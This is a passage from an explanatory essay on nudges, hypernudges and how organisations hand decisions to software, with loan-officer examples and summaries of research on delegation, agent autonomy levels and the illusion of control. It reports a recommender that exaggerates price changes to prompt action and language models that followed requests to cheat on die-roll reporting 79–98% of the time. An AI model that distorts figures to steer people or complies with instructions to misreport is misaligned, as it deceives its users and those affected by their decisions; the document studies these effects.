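Yeung introduced the term "hypernudge" for nudges that software keeps adjusting as new data come in. She contrasts a speed hump with Google Maps. The hump slows down every vehicle, including ambulances, while Google Maps works out directions for one driver from the car's position and the traffic. A driver can speed over the hump and be done with it, but one who ignores a turn soon gets new directions from wherever the car is now.

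The adjustments draw on three kinds of feedback, which a bank's lending software could also use. The first is how the person responds. If an officer tends to change pre-filled refusals early in the day, the software could save borderline cases for the afternoon. The second is data sent back to the system's designer, who can store it and use it for something else. The third is how all the system's users respond. If officers in other branches respond to a red warning, this officer could start to get red warnings too.

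A single change at Facebook can also affect millions of people at once, whereas a speed hump affects one or two vehicles at a time. Yeung cites an experiment in which Facebook altered the news feeds of nearly 700,000 users to see whether the emotions in the feeds changed what they posted.

Mills thinks that Yeung's account doesn't separate hypernudges clearly enough from ordinary nudges. He defines a hypernudge as a system of nudges that changes over time and in response to feedback. He doesn't count the personalised messages to students as a hypernudge, because they changed only at fixed intervals and only in response to each student's own progress. He also doubts that a speed hump is a nudge, since ignoring one can damage the car.

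This seems the more useful definition for an organisation, because an auditor can tell from it what to inspect. An auditor could check a fixed nudge by looking at the form once. With a hypernudge, officers may see a different form in April from the one the auditor approved in March, and two officers may see different forms on the same day. The auditor would need to know the rules that determine how the system changes, and if the system learned them from data, its designers may not be able to state them.

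### Recommendations that exaggerate

An adviser can also steer people by choosing a number for its effect on them. Garcia, Tolvanen and Wagner (2023), in *Strategic Responses to Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied nine hotels that got price recommendations from an independent company's algorithm. The hotels' managers set the actual prices. They could accept a recommendation with one click, but to set a different price they had to open other screens and type it in.

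The company and the managers both wanted the hotels to make more money. They disagreed only because changing prices takes a manager time and takes the algorithm none. Managers updated the price for a given room and date about once a month, while the algorithm updated its recommendations about four times as often. The company could get managers to act more often by exaggerating the recommended changes, since a larger change suggests a larger loss from doing nothing.

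Suppose a hotel room is priced at 100, the best price is 110, and a price that is wrong by d costs the hotel 0.1 × d². Leaving the price alone then loses 10. If dealing with the price takes effort that the manager values at 12, an honest recommendation of 110 isn't worth acting on. A recommendation of 112 appears to save 14.4, so a manager who trusts it accepts. The hotel actually gains 9.6, but the manager has put in effort worth 12.

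The exaggeration persists even when managers know about it. If they expect every recommended change to be 20% too large, they read 112 as 110, and an unexaggerated 110 as about 108. On a quiet day, when any gain above 8 justifies the effort, they accept 112 because they expect it to gain 9.6, but ignore an unexaggerated 110 because they expect it to gain only 6.7. The company therefore has to keep exaggerating for managers to read its recommendations correctly.

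Garcia and colleagues estimate that the recommended changes were about 20% too large, ranging from 5% to 50% across the hotels. They inferred this from a model of how managers and the company behave, which assumes that managers know how large the exaggeration is. The estimate is based partly on the prices that managers typed in themselves, where a recommended change of 1% went with an actual change of only 0.72%. If managers were only discounting for exaggeration, this would imply that the recommendations were 39% too large. The estimate is lower because managers are more likely to bother typing in a price when what they know contradicts the recommendation.

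When managers changed a price, they copied the recommendation 84% of the time, and this rose to 95% when the recommended change was more than 10% of the current price. The model's explanation is that a large recommendation gets the attention of busy managers, who then have no time to do more than accept it.

The arrangement worked poorly for the hotels. According to the model, it reduced the expected loss from wrong prices by only 1–2% compared with never changing prices. Letting the algorithm set prices would have reduced the loss by 4–36%, depending on the hotel. About 80% of the improvement would come from changing prices more often and only 10% from ending the exaggeration, so the managers' lack of time did far more damage than the company's bias. If the model is right, these figures weaken the assumption that leaving the final decision to a person protects the organisation.

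### Predictions that change the choice

A machine may be able to influence people without recommending anything, if they believe it can predict what they will do. Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, tested this with 1,305 people and a version of Newcomb's paradox, a puzzle in decision theory. Participants could take two boxes, A and B, or only Box B. Box A held $1, and Box B held either $3 or nothing. The researchers told participants that an AI system had already predicted their choice, and that Box B held $3 only if the system had predicted they would take Box B alone.

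The boxes' contents can't change once the prediction is made, so taking both boxes always pays $1 more. But someone might treat their own choice as a clue to what the AI predicted. If they think the AI is right with probability q, they expect 3q dollars from taking only Box B and 1 + 3(1 − q) dollars from taking both. Taking only Box B looks better if q is above 2/3.

In the first study, 41% of participants gave up the guaranteed dollar when they thought an AI had made a prediction, compared with 26% when a random wheel decided what was in Box B. In the second, the figures were 42–45% for the AI and 15% for a random process. None of the experiments involved a real prediction, but the shift in choices lowered people's earnings by 11–43%, depending on what the AI had supposedly predicted.

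Participants in the second study were not told how accurate the AI was, and on average they guessed that it was right about 62% of the time. That is better than chance but below the 2/3 needed to justify giving up the dollar, even for someone who treated their own choice as tied to the prediction. Some participants presumably guessed higher, but those who gave up the dollar did not, on average, think the AI was much more accurate than the others did. Naito and Shirado suggest that the two groups differed in whether they saw their choice as tied to the prediction. People who knew more about AI were more likely to give up the dollar, so ignorance is an unlikely explanation.

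The effect also persisted despite some contrary evidence. In another study, participants made the choice five times, and the AI predicted each time that they would take both boxes. The share who took only Box B fell, but it was still 31% in the last round. The AI's predictions never changed, but they appeared to become more accurate as more people took both boxes.

Predictions from human experts also influence people's choices. When the researchers described everyday situations such as a job interview, people chose the equivalent of Box B in 27% of cases with an AI prediction, 37% with a human expert's prediction and 11% with no prediction. The experiments suggest that a manager who tells staff that software has predicted who will resign or miss a target could change what they do. But an office is very different from a choice between two boxes, and staff might also react because they expect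 the manager to act on the prediction.

### Whose interest the steering serves

Economists call a person who acts for someone else an "agent" and the person they act for a "principal". Problems arise when the agent knows more than the principal and wants something different. Wagner (2020), in *Economic patterns in a world with artificial intelligence*, argues that AI turns this pair into a triangle of the user, the AI agent and the company that provides it. The AI agent works for the user but belongs to the provider, which is meant to serve the user as a supplier but also has its own purposes for the software. Wagner compares this to temporary work, in which an employer directs workers supplied by an agency.

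The provider usually knows much more than the user. It can combine data from many customers and many kinds of software, while the user sees one screen. Wagner thinks the conflict of interest is obvious in free consumer services that earn their money from advertising.

Even when a bank pays for its software, the provider's interests can differ from the bank's. If the provider earns a fee for every loan the bank makes, it would prefer a form that opens with "approve" already selected. The officer in the earlier example would leave that answer in place for any risk up to 20%, although loans with a risk above 16.7% lose money for the bank. Each loan between those two levels would cost the bank up to 2 on average and earn the provider a fee, without the provider giving anyone a false estimate.

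The hotels show that a conflict can arise even when the provider and the customer both want higher profits, because the provider doesn't bear the cost of the manager's time. A workplace also adds a fourth party to the triangle, because the organisation buys the software but someone else uses it. Nyman argues that people who promote AI nudges at work assume that workers and the organisation have no conflict of interest. That assumption is reasonable for a reminder to update a password, but Uber's drivers had good reason to reject it.

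### The dispute over nudging and autonomy

Sunstein defends nudging on the grounds that there is no neutral way to present a choice, an argument Koralus sets out in order to criticise. Whoever designs a pension form, for example, has to count people who don't respond as either in the plan or out of it. It seems sensible to pick the option that leaves most people better off, and anyone who disagrees can still opt out. Sunstein accepts that some nudges are wrong because they serve illicit ends, and he wants officials to be transparent and avoid manipulation.

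A third option is to have no default and make everyone answer. In the loan example, if both answers take the same effort, the effort no longer affects the comparison and the officer goes back to the correct cut-off of 1/6. However, the extra effort can outweigh the benefit. With a pre-filled refusal, the bank misses out on at most 2 for each applicant whose risk is between 13.3% and 16.7%, and an average of 1 if their risks are evenly spread. If answering always takes effort worth 2, the officer spends that much on every file, including those the default would have handled correctly. Koralus accepts that people don't have enough attention to make every choice in this way.

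He doesn't accept that nudging is therefore inevitable. A choice can have some arrangement without anyone having designed it to influence people, just as many old cities grew without a planner. He also thinks the power of framing is easy to overstate, because many ways of presenting a choice lead to similar results and experience weakens some known effects. Some researchers argue that no evidence for nudges remains after correcting for publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish positive results. If they are right, both the benefits and the dangers of nudging are smaller than people think. But that criticism concerns ordinary nudges, and a system that keeps trying new prompts and retains those that work could have larger effects.

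The main autonomy objection is that people can't weigh an influence they can't see. Yeung describes an ideal autonomous decision as one that a person reaches by deliberating and can justify with reasons they endorse. Many nudges work by exploiting weaknesses in people's thinking, so on this view they are a kind of deception even when they serve a good purpose. The hotel managers could see a number and discount it if they thought it was exaggerated, but an officer whose software has moved an applicant to the bottom of the queue sees no recommendation to discount.

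The objection applies strongly to ranking, filtering and personalised timing, less to a ticked box that everyone can see, and hardly at all to the chess alerts, which made people think more. It also matters who decides that the influence is acceptable. An officer who agreed to a system that puts urgent cases first would be steered by a rule they had endorsed.

Yeung doubts that disclosing nudges and getting people's consent is enough, and Mills argues that hypernudges make nudges harder to avoid and understand. The officer would learn almost nothing from a notice that the software "may personalise your screen". The bank could learn more by testing its own form. For applicants whose risk is close to 1/6, it could pre-fill "refuse" on a random half of the files and "approve" on the other half. The difference in refusals would show how many of these decisions depended on the default. But some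 people would then get loans because of random assignment, and Mills counts being experimented on as a burden in itself.

Koralus wants designers to build AI that asks people useful questions, as Socrates did, and leaves the judgment to them. The attention signals in the chess experiment were a simple step in this direction, and they improved people's later decisions. But more choice may not always strengthen people's judgment. In the training experiment, students who could decide when to see the answer learned less than half as much as those who could not.

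## How machines come to take decisions

A firm can hand decisions to a machine just by changing what happens when nobody responds. The hotel managers who left most price recommendations unanswered kept their old prices, because a price changed only when a manager acted. If each new price had taken effect unless a manager objected, the same busy managers would have ended up with the algorithm's prices almost everywhere.

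### Approval, veto, referral and full delegation

The bank in the loan example could give its software four different parts in granting loans:

- With approval before action, the software proposes a loan and waits for the officer to agree.
- With action unless vetoed, it announces the loan and pays out after a day if the officer hasn't objected.
- With referral of exceptions, it decides ordinary applications itself and passes the unusual ones to the officer.
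- With full delegation and later review, it decides every application, and the officer checks some of the results afterwards.

Approval is still a form of machine advice, because no money moves without the officer's consent. The other arrangements delegate the decision to the machine, except for the files that a referral system sends to the officer.

Suppose software selects 100 loan applications to grant in a day, and the officer has time to read 40 files and objects to one in twenty. With approval, the bank pays out 38 loans and 60 applicants wait. With a veto, it pays out 98 loans, including 60 that nobody has read. The officer does the same work and reaches the same opinions in both cases. A referral system also pays out 60 unread loans, but if it picks the most doubtful files for the officer to read, the officer may find four or five to refuse instead of two. With full delegation, the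 bank pays out all 100 loans, and the officer later finds two that it should not have made.

Which arrangement works best depends partly on how much harm a delay does. A loan decision can usually wait a day, but a customer at a till can't wait that long for someone at the bank to approve a card payment. A veto is also useful only if the person holding it has time to look into the case. A loan officer who has ten seconds rather than a week can only rely on instinct.

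Shrestha, Ben-Menahem and von Krogh (2019), in *Organizational Decision-Making Structures in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, classify decision-making structures by the roles that humans and AI play in them. Their categories are full delegation to the AI, sequences in which one passes its result to the other, and aggregation, in which both decide and the organisation combines their answers.

When software and people decide in sequence, either can go first. Software might cut 500 applications for a business grant to 20 and let a committee choose the winners, or the committee might pick 20 deserving businesses and let software choose those most likely to survive. In approval before action, the AI goes first and a person second. Referral uses that same order for exceptions and full delegation to the AI for all other cases.

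Shrestha and his co-authors work out which structure suits a decision by comparing people and AI on five points: how precisely someone can specify what to look for, whether people can interpret the process and its outcome, how many options there are, how fast the decision must be, and whether it can be replicated. Screening card payments looks like a good candidate for delegation to AI, since a bank has millions to check, little time for each and a fairly clear idea of what fraud looks like. Deciding whether to buy a rival bank looks like a poor candidate.

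Combining judgments can take less work than it seems. An officer and the software could each decide every file without seeing the other's answer, and a second officer could decide only the files on which they disagree. If each officer is right 80% of the time, the software is right 85% of the time and their errors are independent, the first officer and the software agree on the right answer for 68% of files and disagree on 29%. The second officer decides 80% of those disagreements correctly, so the bank gets about 91% of files right. Officers read each file only 1.29 times on average. The gain in accuracy would be smaller if both officers and the software tended to make the same mistakes.

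*Optimal Integration*, a theoretical paper on decisions that pass through several layers, gives a reason to doubt the common assumption that a machine should prepare a decision and a person should finish it. The final layer may be the best one and still not remove the most errors, because its main job is to avoid adding new ones. When the paper applies its theory to generative AI, the AI becomes more likely to be the final decision maker, which saves human effort but risks letting its fabrications through.

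### When a case is worth referring

A referral system needs a rule for picking the exceptions. Let q be the probability that an applicant will default. If the software grants the loan and the applicant defaults, the error costs the bank 50. A review costs 2 in the officer's time and catches 60% of these errors. On average, reviewing a loan that the software wants to grant therefore gains the bank

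0.6 × 50 × q − 2 = 30q − 2,

which is above zero when q is above 1/15, or about 6.7%. More generally, if a review costs c and catches a share r of errors that cost L each, it pays when q is above c/(rL).

With these numbers, the bank makes a loan with a 5% risk without reviewing it, even though a review would cut the chance of a bad loan to 2%. That reduction is worth only 1.5 to the bank, less than the cost of the officer's time. *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, also by Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, reaches a similar theoretical conclusion, that people will delegate some decisions to machines even when human input would improve them.

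The cut-off is sensitive to the assumptions. If an error costs 500, the cut-off falls to about 0.7%, and the officer should review nearly everything. It doubles to 13.3% if the officer catches only 30% of errors, or if the review comes after payment and the bank can recover only half the money from the bad loans it catches.

Reviewers can also spoil good decisions. If the officer turns down 10% of the applicants who would have repaid, each of whom is worth 10, the gain from review becomes

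30q − (1 − q) − 2 = 31q − 3,

and the cut-off rises to about 9.7%. The officer can also rescue people whom the software would refuse. If the officer spots 60% of those who would have repaid and wrongly accepts 10% of those who would not, reviewing a refusal gains

6(1 − q) − 5q − 2 = 4 − 11q,

which is above zero when q is below about 36%. The bank should then let the software lend to anyone with a risk below 9.7%, refuse anyone above 36% and send the officer everyone in between.

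Some experiments support sorting cases this way. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* reports an online fact-checking experiment in which people put in less effort when they saw a confident AI prediction, and the best policy automated the cases where the AI was confident. In an experiment with 196 participants, Hemmer, Westphal and Schemmer found that people performed better and were more satisfied with the task when an AI delegated cases to them, whether or not they knew it had. The researchers attribute this to participants' stronger belief in their own abilities, so people may feel more capable even when a machine chooses their cases.

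The rule's main weakness is that it relies on the software's estimate of q. If the software puts the risk for market traders at 3% when it is really 12%, it won't refer their loans, and the bank may notice only when the traders default months later. Reviewing a random sample of the unreferred loans would reveal the problem sooner. Each of these reviews loses money on average, by the rule's arithmetic, but the bank may still want them to check the software's estimates.

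### How review disappears case by case

Suppose the bank uses the simple cut-off of 6.7% and grants 100 loans a month to each of five types of applicant. The table shows the share of the software's loans that would default without review. The shares halve and then halve again because the software gets better at choosing borrowers.

| Type of applicant | At first | After one halving | After two halvings |
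|---|---|---|---|
| Salaried, long credit record | 2% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Salaried, short credit record | 5% | 2.5% | 1.25% |
| Self-employed | 8%, reviewed | 4% | 2% |
| New business | 12%, reviewed | 6% | 3% |
| No credit record | 16%, reviewed | 8%, reviewed | 4% |

At first, officers review 300 of the 500 loans each month, and the reviews gain the bank 480 after paying for the officers' time. After one halving, they review 100 loans and the gain falls to 40, and after a second halving they review none.

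The bank can end human review without anyone deciding to abolish it. A manager who applies the same sensible rule every year will remove review from one type of loan after another, saving money each time. Review of the last type may end sooner than the rule implies, because a monthly gain of 40 may not justify keeping a trained officer available.

Better software need not end human review, however. A bank with better software might start lending to people it used to turn away, and the software may do badly on these unfamiliar cases. The bank might also make larger loans, on which errors cost more. Loan officers would then review different cases, and the bank might still need as many of them.

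### Why a firm may let the less accurate party decide

The referral rule treats the officer's 60% catch rate as fixed, but people may put in less effort when a machine is likely to make the decision anyway. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) adapts Aghion and Tirole's theory of authority to this problem. In the model, a firm must give the final decision to either an employee or an AI, and the AI picks whatever is best for the firm.

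The employee and the firm prefer different projects. The firm's favourite is worth B to the firm and βb to the employee, while the employee's favourite is worth αB to the firm and b to the employee. The parameters α and β, both above 0 and at most 1, measure how closely the two sides' interests match. Other projects are so bad that nobody would choose a project without knowing what it is worth. With probability E, the AI learns what each project is worth. The employee learns this with probability e, and a higher e takes more effort.

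Whoever has authority chooses their own favourite if they know the payoffs, and otherwise accepts the other's suggestion. If neither knows, nothing happens and both get 0. The firm can therefore expect

- eαB + (1 − e)EB if the employee has authority, and
- EB + (1 − E)eαB if the AI has authority.

If e were the same in both cases, the firm would never do worse if the AI had authority, because the AI picks the firm's favourite whenever it can. But the employee has more reason to investigate when they have authority, because learning the payoffs is then worth (1 − Eβ)b to them. When the AI has authority, learning the payoffs is worth (1 − E)b, because the employee's knowledge matters only if the AI fails.

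For example, let B = 1, b = 0.5, E = 0.6, α = 0.95 and β = 0.2, and let effort cost the employee e²/2. The employee learns the payoffs 44% of the time with authority and 20% without it. The firm gets 0.754 on average if the employee decides and 0.676 if the AI does. The firm does better by giving authority to the employee, who knows the answer less often than the AI, because authority makes the employee work harder and the AI is still there as a backup.

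The employee's interests must be close enough to the firm's for this to work. In the example, the AI should decide if α is below about 0.73. If E is at least α, the AI should always decide, however hard the employee would work.

A more reliable AI can even make the firm worse off. If b is 1 instead of 0.5, an employee with no AI always learns the payoffs, and the firm gets 0.95. If the firm adds the AI from the example and leaves the employee in charge, the employee learns the payoffs only 88% of the time, and the firm gets 0.908.

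Athey and her co-authors conclude that a firm might want any of four kinds of AI. A "replacement" AI is so good that it makes the decisions and the employee's effort is unimportant. An "augmentation" AI helps an employee who keeps authority, and the firm wants it to be as good as possible. An "unreliable" AI has authority, but the firm makes it less reliable than it could be so that the employee keeps working. With an "antagonistic" AI, the employee has authority, and the firm biases the AI towards choices the employee dislikes so that the employee works harder to avoid having to accept one.

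Few firms seem likely to set out to build an antagonistic AI, and the model assumes that staff can't leave, though they might if they discovered one. The model also leaves out other ways to motivate people. A bank that could pay officers for catching bad loans would have less need to motivate them with authority. The basic point still seems right, as long as the authority is real. An officer whose manager reverses every departure from the software's choice has little reason to investigate. Referral avoids some of this problem, because the officer still decides the cases where the software is least useful.

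### Levels of autonomy for AI agents

Designers face similar choices with AI agents, which are programs that use an AI model to take actions such as browsing the web, running code or sending messages. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) proposes five levels based on the user's role. The last column matches these levels with the arrangements described above.

| Level | User's role | What the agent does | Nearest arrangement |
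|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Helps on request and does nothing without the user's say | Advice, with approval before action |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work, and the user can take over at any time | A mixture |
| 3 | Consultant | Leads the work and asks for the user's preferences and expertise | Delegation with consultation |
| 4 | Approver | Works alone unless it gets stuck or reaches a consequential action | Referral of exceptions |
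| 5 | Observer | Works alone while the user can only watch or switch it off | Full delegation |

The name "approver" is a little misleading, because the user approves a few steps and delegates the rest. A level 4 agent writing a research report might ask for a password or for confirmation of the report's format, but it chooses the sources, data and methods itself. Feng and his co-authors leave open how to stop these approvals from becoming "meaningless rubber stamping", and how an agent can reliably identify which actions are important enough to need approval.

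"Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents" mainly argues that an agent's autonomy is a design decision, separate from its capability. A very capable agent can ask before every action, and a simple one can run unsupervised on a narrow task. The paper proposes that independent bodies certify the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. To find that level, a tester would start with no user involvement and add more until the agent passed the test. This method fits awkwardly with the paper's argument, because a more capable agent may pass with less help and so receive a higher level, even if its designers never meant people to supervise it less.

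*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for agents that organisations build for their own use, adopts all five of Feng's levels and requires stricter controls at the higher ones. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares several competing scales, which can use the same word for opposite roles. The "consultant" is the AI at level 2 of one scale but the user at level 3 of Feng's.

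*Defining AI Agents* also states that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation. That may be true if full autonomy means performing all tasks without oversight. But on Feng's scale, loan software that ran all night with an off-switch as the only human control would already be at level 5.

### What organisations and users do at present

*Algorithmic management in the workplace* (OECD, 2025) reports a survey of over 6,000 mid-level managers about their firms' use of software that fully or partly automates tasks managers traditionally did themselves. It found that 90% of firms in the United States used at least one such tool, compared with an average of 79% in France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and 40% in Japan.

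These figures are weaker evidence of delegated decisions than they seem, because the survey counted a firm as an adopter whether its software suggested a rota or imposed one. The survey also covered 15 uses, from allocating shifts to tracking workers' fatigue, and the software didn't have to involve AI.

In the four European countries, 69% of firms used software to instruct workers and 67% to monitor them, but only 35% used it to evaluate them. Across all six countries, 23% used it to reward good performance and 14% to sanction poor performance. This pattern fits the referral rule, which calls for more caution where mistakes do more harm, but the OECD points out that regulation and the attitudes of firms and workers could also explain it.

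Among managers who used the tools, 60% thought the tools improved their decisions, partly by giving them more autonomy to decide. But 28% thought it was unclear who was accountable when a decision was wrong, and 27% said they couldn't follow the software's logic. These are the managers' own opinions, and the survey did not test whether their decisions improved. The OECD is rerunning its surveys of workers and employers in 2026.

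Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives more direct evidence on how individuals supervise AI agents. It analyses the use of Claude Code, the company's agent for writing software. By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, but users can let it act without asking. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it take every action without asking in about 20% of sessions, and those who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

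More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is a stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping. Anthropic concludes that, with experience, people shift from approving each step to watching the agent and stepping in when something goes wrong.

The Decoder, a technology news site, stressed that experienced users grant the agent much more freedom but don't intervene much more often. In 32% of interruptions, users stopped the agent to correct it or give it missing technical context. In others, they stopped it because it was slow or because they already had what they needed. If the same proportion holds for experienced users, they corrected or informed the agent in only about 3% of turns. The agent may have rarely needed help, or users may have missed many of its mistakes, but the data don't show which.

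Claude Code also refers decisions to the user. On the most complex tasks, it stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. This is useful if the agent can detect when a task is beyond its ability, but Anthropic warns that it may not be stopping at the right moments.

The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% grew from under 25 to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat. A person who approves each action can't step away for that long.

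Anthropic also examined nearly a million actions by agents that other organisations had built on its models. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of them, and only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. People were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones, where mistakes might be harder to spot. This is probably because approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows.

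These figures come from Anthropic's study of its own products, and its own AI did the classifying. Anthropic also can't see whether a customer's staff check an agent's work later. Nearly half of the actions were in software engineering, where people can often test or undo the result, so a bank's agents may be harder to supervise. But use is growing quickly. In a later Anthropic report, based on about 400,000 Claude Code sessions up to April 2026, average use was 20 hours a week.

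### How instructions change what people delegate

When an organisation fully delegates a decision to a machine, its instructions may be the only human contribution to each case. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues tested whether the form of the instructions affects how honest people are. Participants rolled a die ten times and received as many US cents as the number they reported for each roll, so they could earn more by lying.

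In the first study, 597 people either reported die rolls themselves or delegated the reporting to a machine. Some of those who delegated wrote rules stating what the machine should report for each roll. Others trained it by choosing a set of example reports that was honest, partly dishonest or all sixes. The rest set a dial that ran from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

About 95% of people were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. The figure fell to about 75% when they delegated the reporting using rules, 50% with example data and 15% with the dial. In a second study, 801 people could choose whether to delegate, and those who delegated behaved in much the same way.

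The researchers think people feel worse about cheating when they have to spell it out. Someone writing a rule must tell the machine to turn a 2 into a 6, but someone turning a dial towards profit can leave the method to the machine. A bank manager who tells software to maximise fee income could likewise avoid thinking about how it will do so.

The 15% figure probably exaggerates the effect. The dial had seven settings and only one counted as honest, so people who chose at random would have been counted as honest about 14% of the time. But the main findings also held when the researchers looked at the size of the reported rolls, so the scoring can't fully explain them.

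The machine's response matters too. In a third study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for human agents and large language models, AI systems that can follow written requests. They did not ask for significantly more cheating from the machines than from people. But Köbis and colleagues found that when the instructions called for full cheating, three of the four models complied 98% of the time and the fourth 79%. Across this task and a tax-reporting task, human agents complied with only about 25–40% of such requests, even though refusing cost them money. A firm that replaces its staff with software may therefore lose a safeguard it never designed, because some employees refuse when told to cheat.

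The models tested included GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Newer models have since replaced them, so these exact rates may no longer hold. Warnings reduced compliance with requests to cheat but usually did not eliminate it. The most effective warning explicitly banned misreporting the die roll and came at the end of the user's instructions. General reminders about fairness worked less well, though they would be easier for an organisation to use because it can't write a separate ban for every way of cheating.

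After trying both doing the task and delegating it, 74% of participants said they would rather do it themselves in future, including most of those who had cheated. Köbis and his co-authors suggest that designers always let people do a task themselves, or even make that the default.

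## Why people feel in control when they are not

In the die-rolling experiments, most people said they would rather do the task themselves in future. Organisations often offer a compromise where a machine does most of the work and a person approves the result, adjusts it or chooses the settings. The person's perceived control, meaning how far they believe they determine a decision or its outcome, may then exceed their actual control. Someone can also control a decision without controlling its outcome. For example, a credit officer might have complete control over whether an applicant gets a loan, but none over whether the applicant loses their job and stops paying.

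### Langer's lottery tickets

The psychologist Ellen Langer named the illusion of control in a 1975 paper that reported six studies. Clark and Wohl (2021), in *Langer's Illusion of Control and the Cognitive Model of Disordered Gambling*, describe the best known of them. Langer sold office workers $1 lottery tickets, which were cards with pictures of football players. She let 27 people choose their card and gave 26 others a card that matched one of the chosen ones. Just before the draw, she asked people to name a price for selling their ticket back to her. Those who had chosen their ticket asked for $8.67 on average, and the others asked for $1.96.

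In another study, Langer gave people lottery tickets they had not chosen. She revealed the ticket's three numbers to some people over several days and to others all at once, then offered everyone a swap for a ticket in a lottery with clearly better odds. Of those who had learned their numbers gradually, 64% kept their original ticket, compared with 32% of the others. Langer concluded that people confuse chance with skill when a game of chance has features that usually go with skill. She identified four such features: choice, involvement, competition and familiarity.

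Prices and swaps are only indirect evidence of what people believe about their chances. Someone might ask more for a ticket because it shows their favourite player, or because they would feel terrible if they sold it and it won, without believing that it is more likely to win. The blog post *the illusion of the illusion of control* (2015) also quotes Kühberger and colleagues, who ran four experiments in the 1990s to replicate the findings of Langer and a later team, and failed each time.

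### Whether choosing is enough

The most thorough test of the role of choice is *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control* (Klusowski, Small and Simmons, 2021). The researchers ran 17 experiments with 10,825 participants and registered their plans in advance. In the first nine, people either chose or were given lottery numbers, colours on a roulette wheel or identical-looking chocolates. Choosing did not make people feel more likely to win or expect to enjoy their chocolate more.

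One experiment checked that the method could detect a sense of control when people really had some. Participants had 50 cents to bet on a number. When each of the six numbers had a 35% chance of winning, people bet 18 cents on average whether or not they had chosen their number. When some numbers had better odds than others, so that choosing helped, those who chose their number bet 25 cents and the others bet 20.

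Klusowski and her co-authors eventually found an effect that looked like Langer's illusion. They hid a prize in one of three identical boxes and asked people to estimate the chance that each box contained it. People who chose their box gave it a 35.6% chance on average, and people who were randomly assigned a box gave theirs 32.1%. But a gap like this can appear even if choosing has no effect on anyone's beliefs. Suppose one person in ten thinks from the start that the middle box has a 60% chance and the others 20% each, while everyone else gives each box a third. If people can choose, those who favour the middle box all take it, and the average estimate for one's own box is 0.9 × 33.3% + 0.1 × 60% = 36%. If the boxes are assigned at random, the average is 33.3%.

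To find out which explanation was right, the researchers also asked some people for their estimates before anyone had a box. They concluded that people's choices reflected beliefs they already had. In *Illusion of Control or Passive Superstition* (2024), Monson, James and colleagues repeated this test with 3,064 people. The share who thought the boxes had unequal chances was 20.7% before getting a box, 22.2% after receiving one at random and 22.0% after choosing one. People who believed in things like horoscopes and unlucky numbers were more likely to think the chances were unequal, but choosing a box made no difference.

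Clicking "approve" therefore seems unlikely, on its own, to convince a credit officer that the loan will turn out well. Clark and Wohl still think Klusowski may have challenged something of a straw man, since Langer treated choice as only one of several factors. Picking one of three boxes takes a few seconds and involves little familiarity or effort, whereas an officer may have approved loans for years.

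### How people judge their own control

In 1998, Suzanne Thompson and colleagues proposed that people judge their control using a shortcut called the control heuristic. People consider whether they intended an outcome and whether it seems connected to something they did. *Illusions of Control*, a 1999 article on this account, adds that the illusion of control is especially likely when people are personally involved, know in advance which outcome they want and focus on success.

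People can judge whether they caused an outcome by whether they wanted it, acted and then saw it happen. This shortcut usually works. Someone who wants light, presses a switch and sees the lamp come on is usually right to think they caused it. The shortcut fails when the lamp would have come on anyway, because people who use it do not consider what would have happened if they had not acted.

Experimenters gave people a button and a light and asked how much control the button had over the light. According to *Success-slope effects on the illusion of control and on remembered success-frequency*, people's ratings rose with how often the light came on, even when the button did nothing. In that paper's own experiment, people rated their control highest when their success rate increased over time.

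If this account is right, approving a machine's recommendations should feel much like being in control. The officer wants to make good loans, clicks "approve", sees the money go out and later learns that 95% of the borrowers repaid. The officer has the intention, the connection and the success, even if the software would have made the same loans alone. The officer might feel more in control as the software improves and fewer borrowers default.

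Adjusting a recommendation should strengthen the feeling of control, because the final number is now partly the officer's own. Suppose the bank refuses loans when an applicant's estimated risk is above 16.7%, and the officer can change the model's estimate by up to 2 percentage points. The officer's adjustments can affect the decision only when the model's estimate is between 14.7% and 18.7%. If the officer lowers an estimate from 24% to 22%, the bank still refuses the loan.

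The effect of a setting is even harder to judge. An officer who switches the software from "balanced" to "cautious" may see several refusals the next day and conclude that the setting works. But the officer never sees what the software would have decided for the same applicants on the old setting.

Professionals are also prone to the illusion. Fenton-O'Creevy and colleagues (2003) asked traders at London investment banks to watch a moving line, resembling a share price, and push it as high as they could with three keys. They warned the traders that the line moved partly at random and said that the keys might have some effect, though the keys had none. Traders who thought they had been more successful scored lower on analysis, risk management and contribution to profits, and they earned less. This doesn't establish that the illusion made them worse traders, since a poor understanding of randomness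 could cause both. But the study gives reason to doubt that experience in a job protects people from the illusion.

An illusion of control can also do some good. Clark and Wohl describe an experiment in which patients with panic disorder breathed air enriched with carbon dioxide, which can cause severe anxiety. Patients had fewer symptoms if they had a dial they believed could reduce the gas, although it did nothing. A credit officer might likewise find the job less stressful if they believe their approval matters. But that belief does not help the applicants, and the bank may wrongly count the approval as a safeguard.

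### Algorithms that people can adjust

People who have seen an algorithm make mistakes are often reluctant to use it. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018) tested whether they would be more willing if they could change its forecasts. Participants forecast how well students had done in a test and chose whether to rely on their own forecasts or an algorithm's. When they had to accept the algorithm's forecasts unchanged, 32% chose it. When they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentile points, or change half of the forecasts as much as they liked, about three-quarters chose it.

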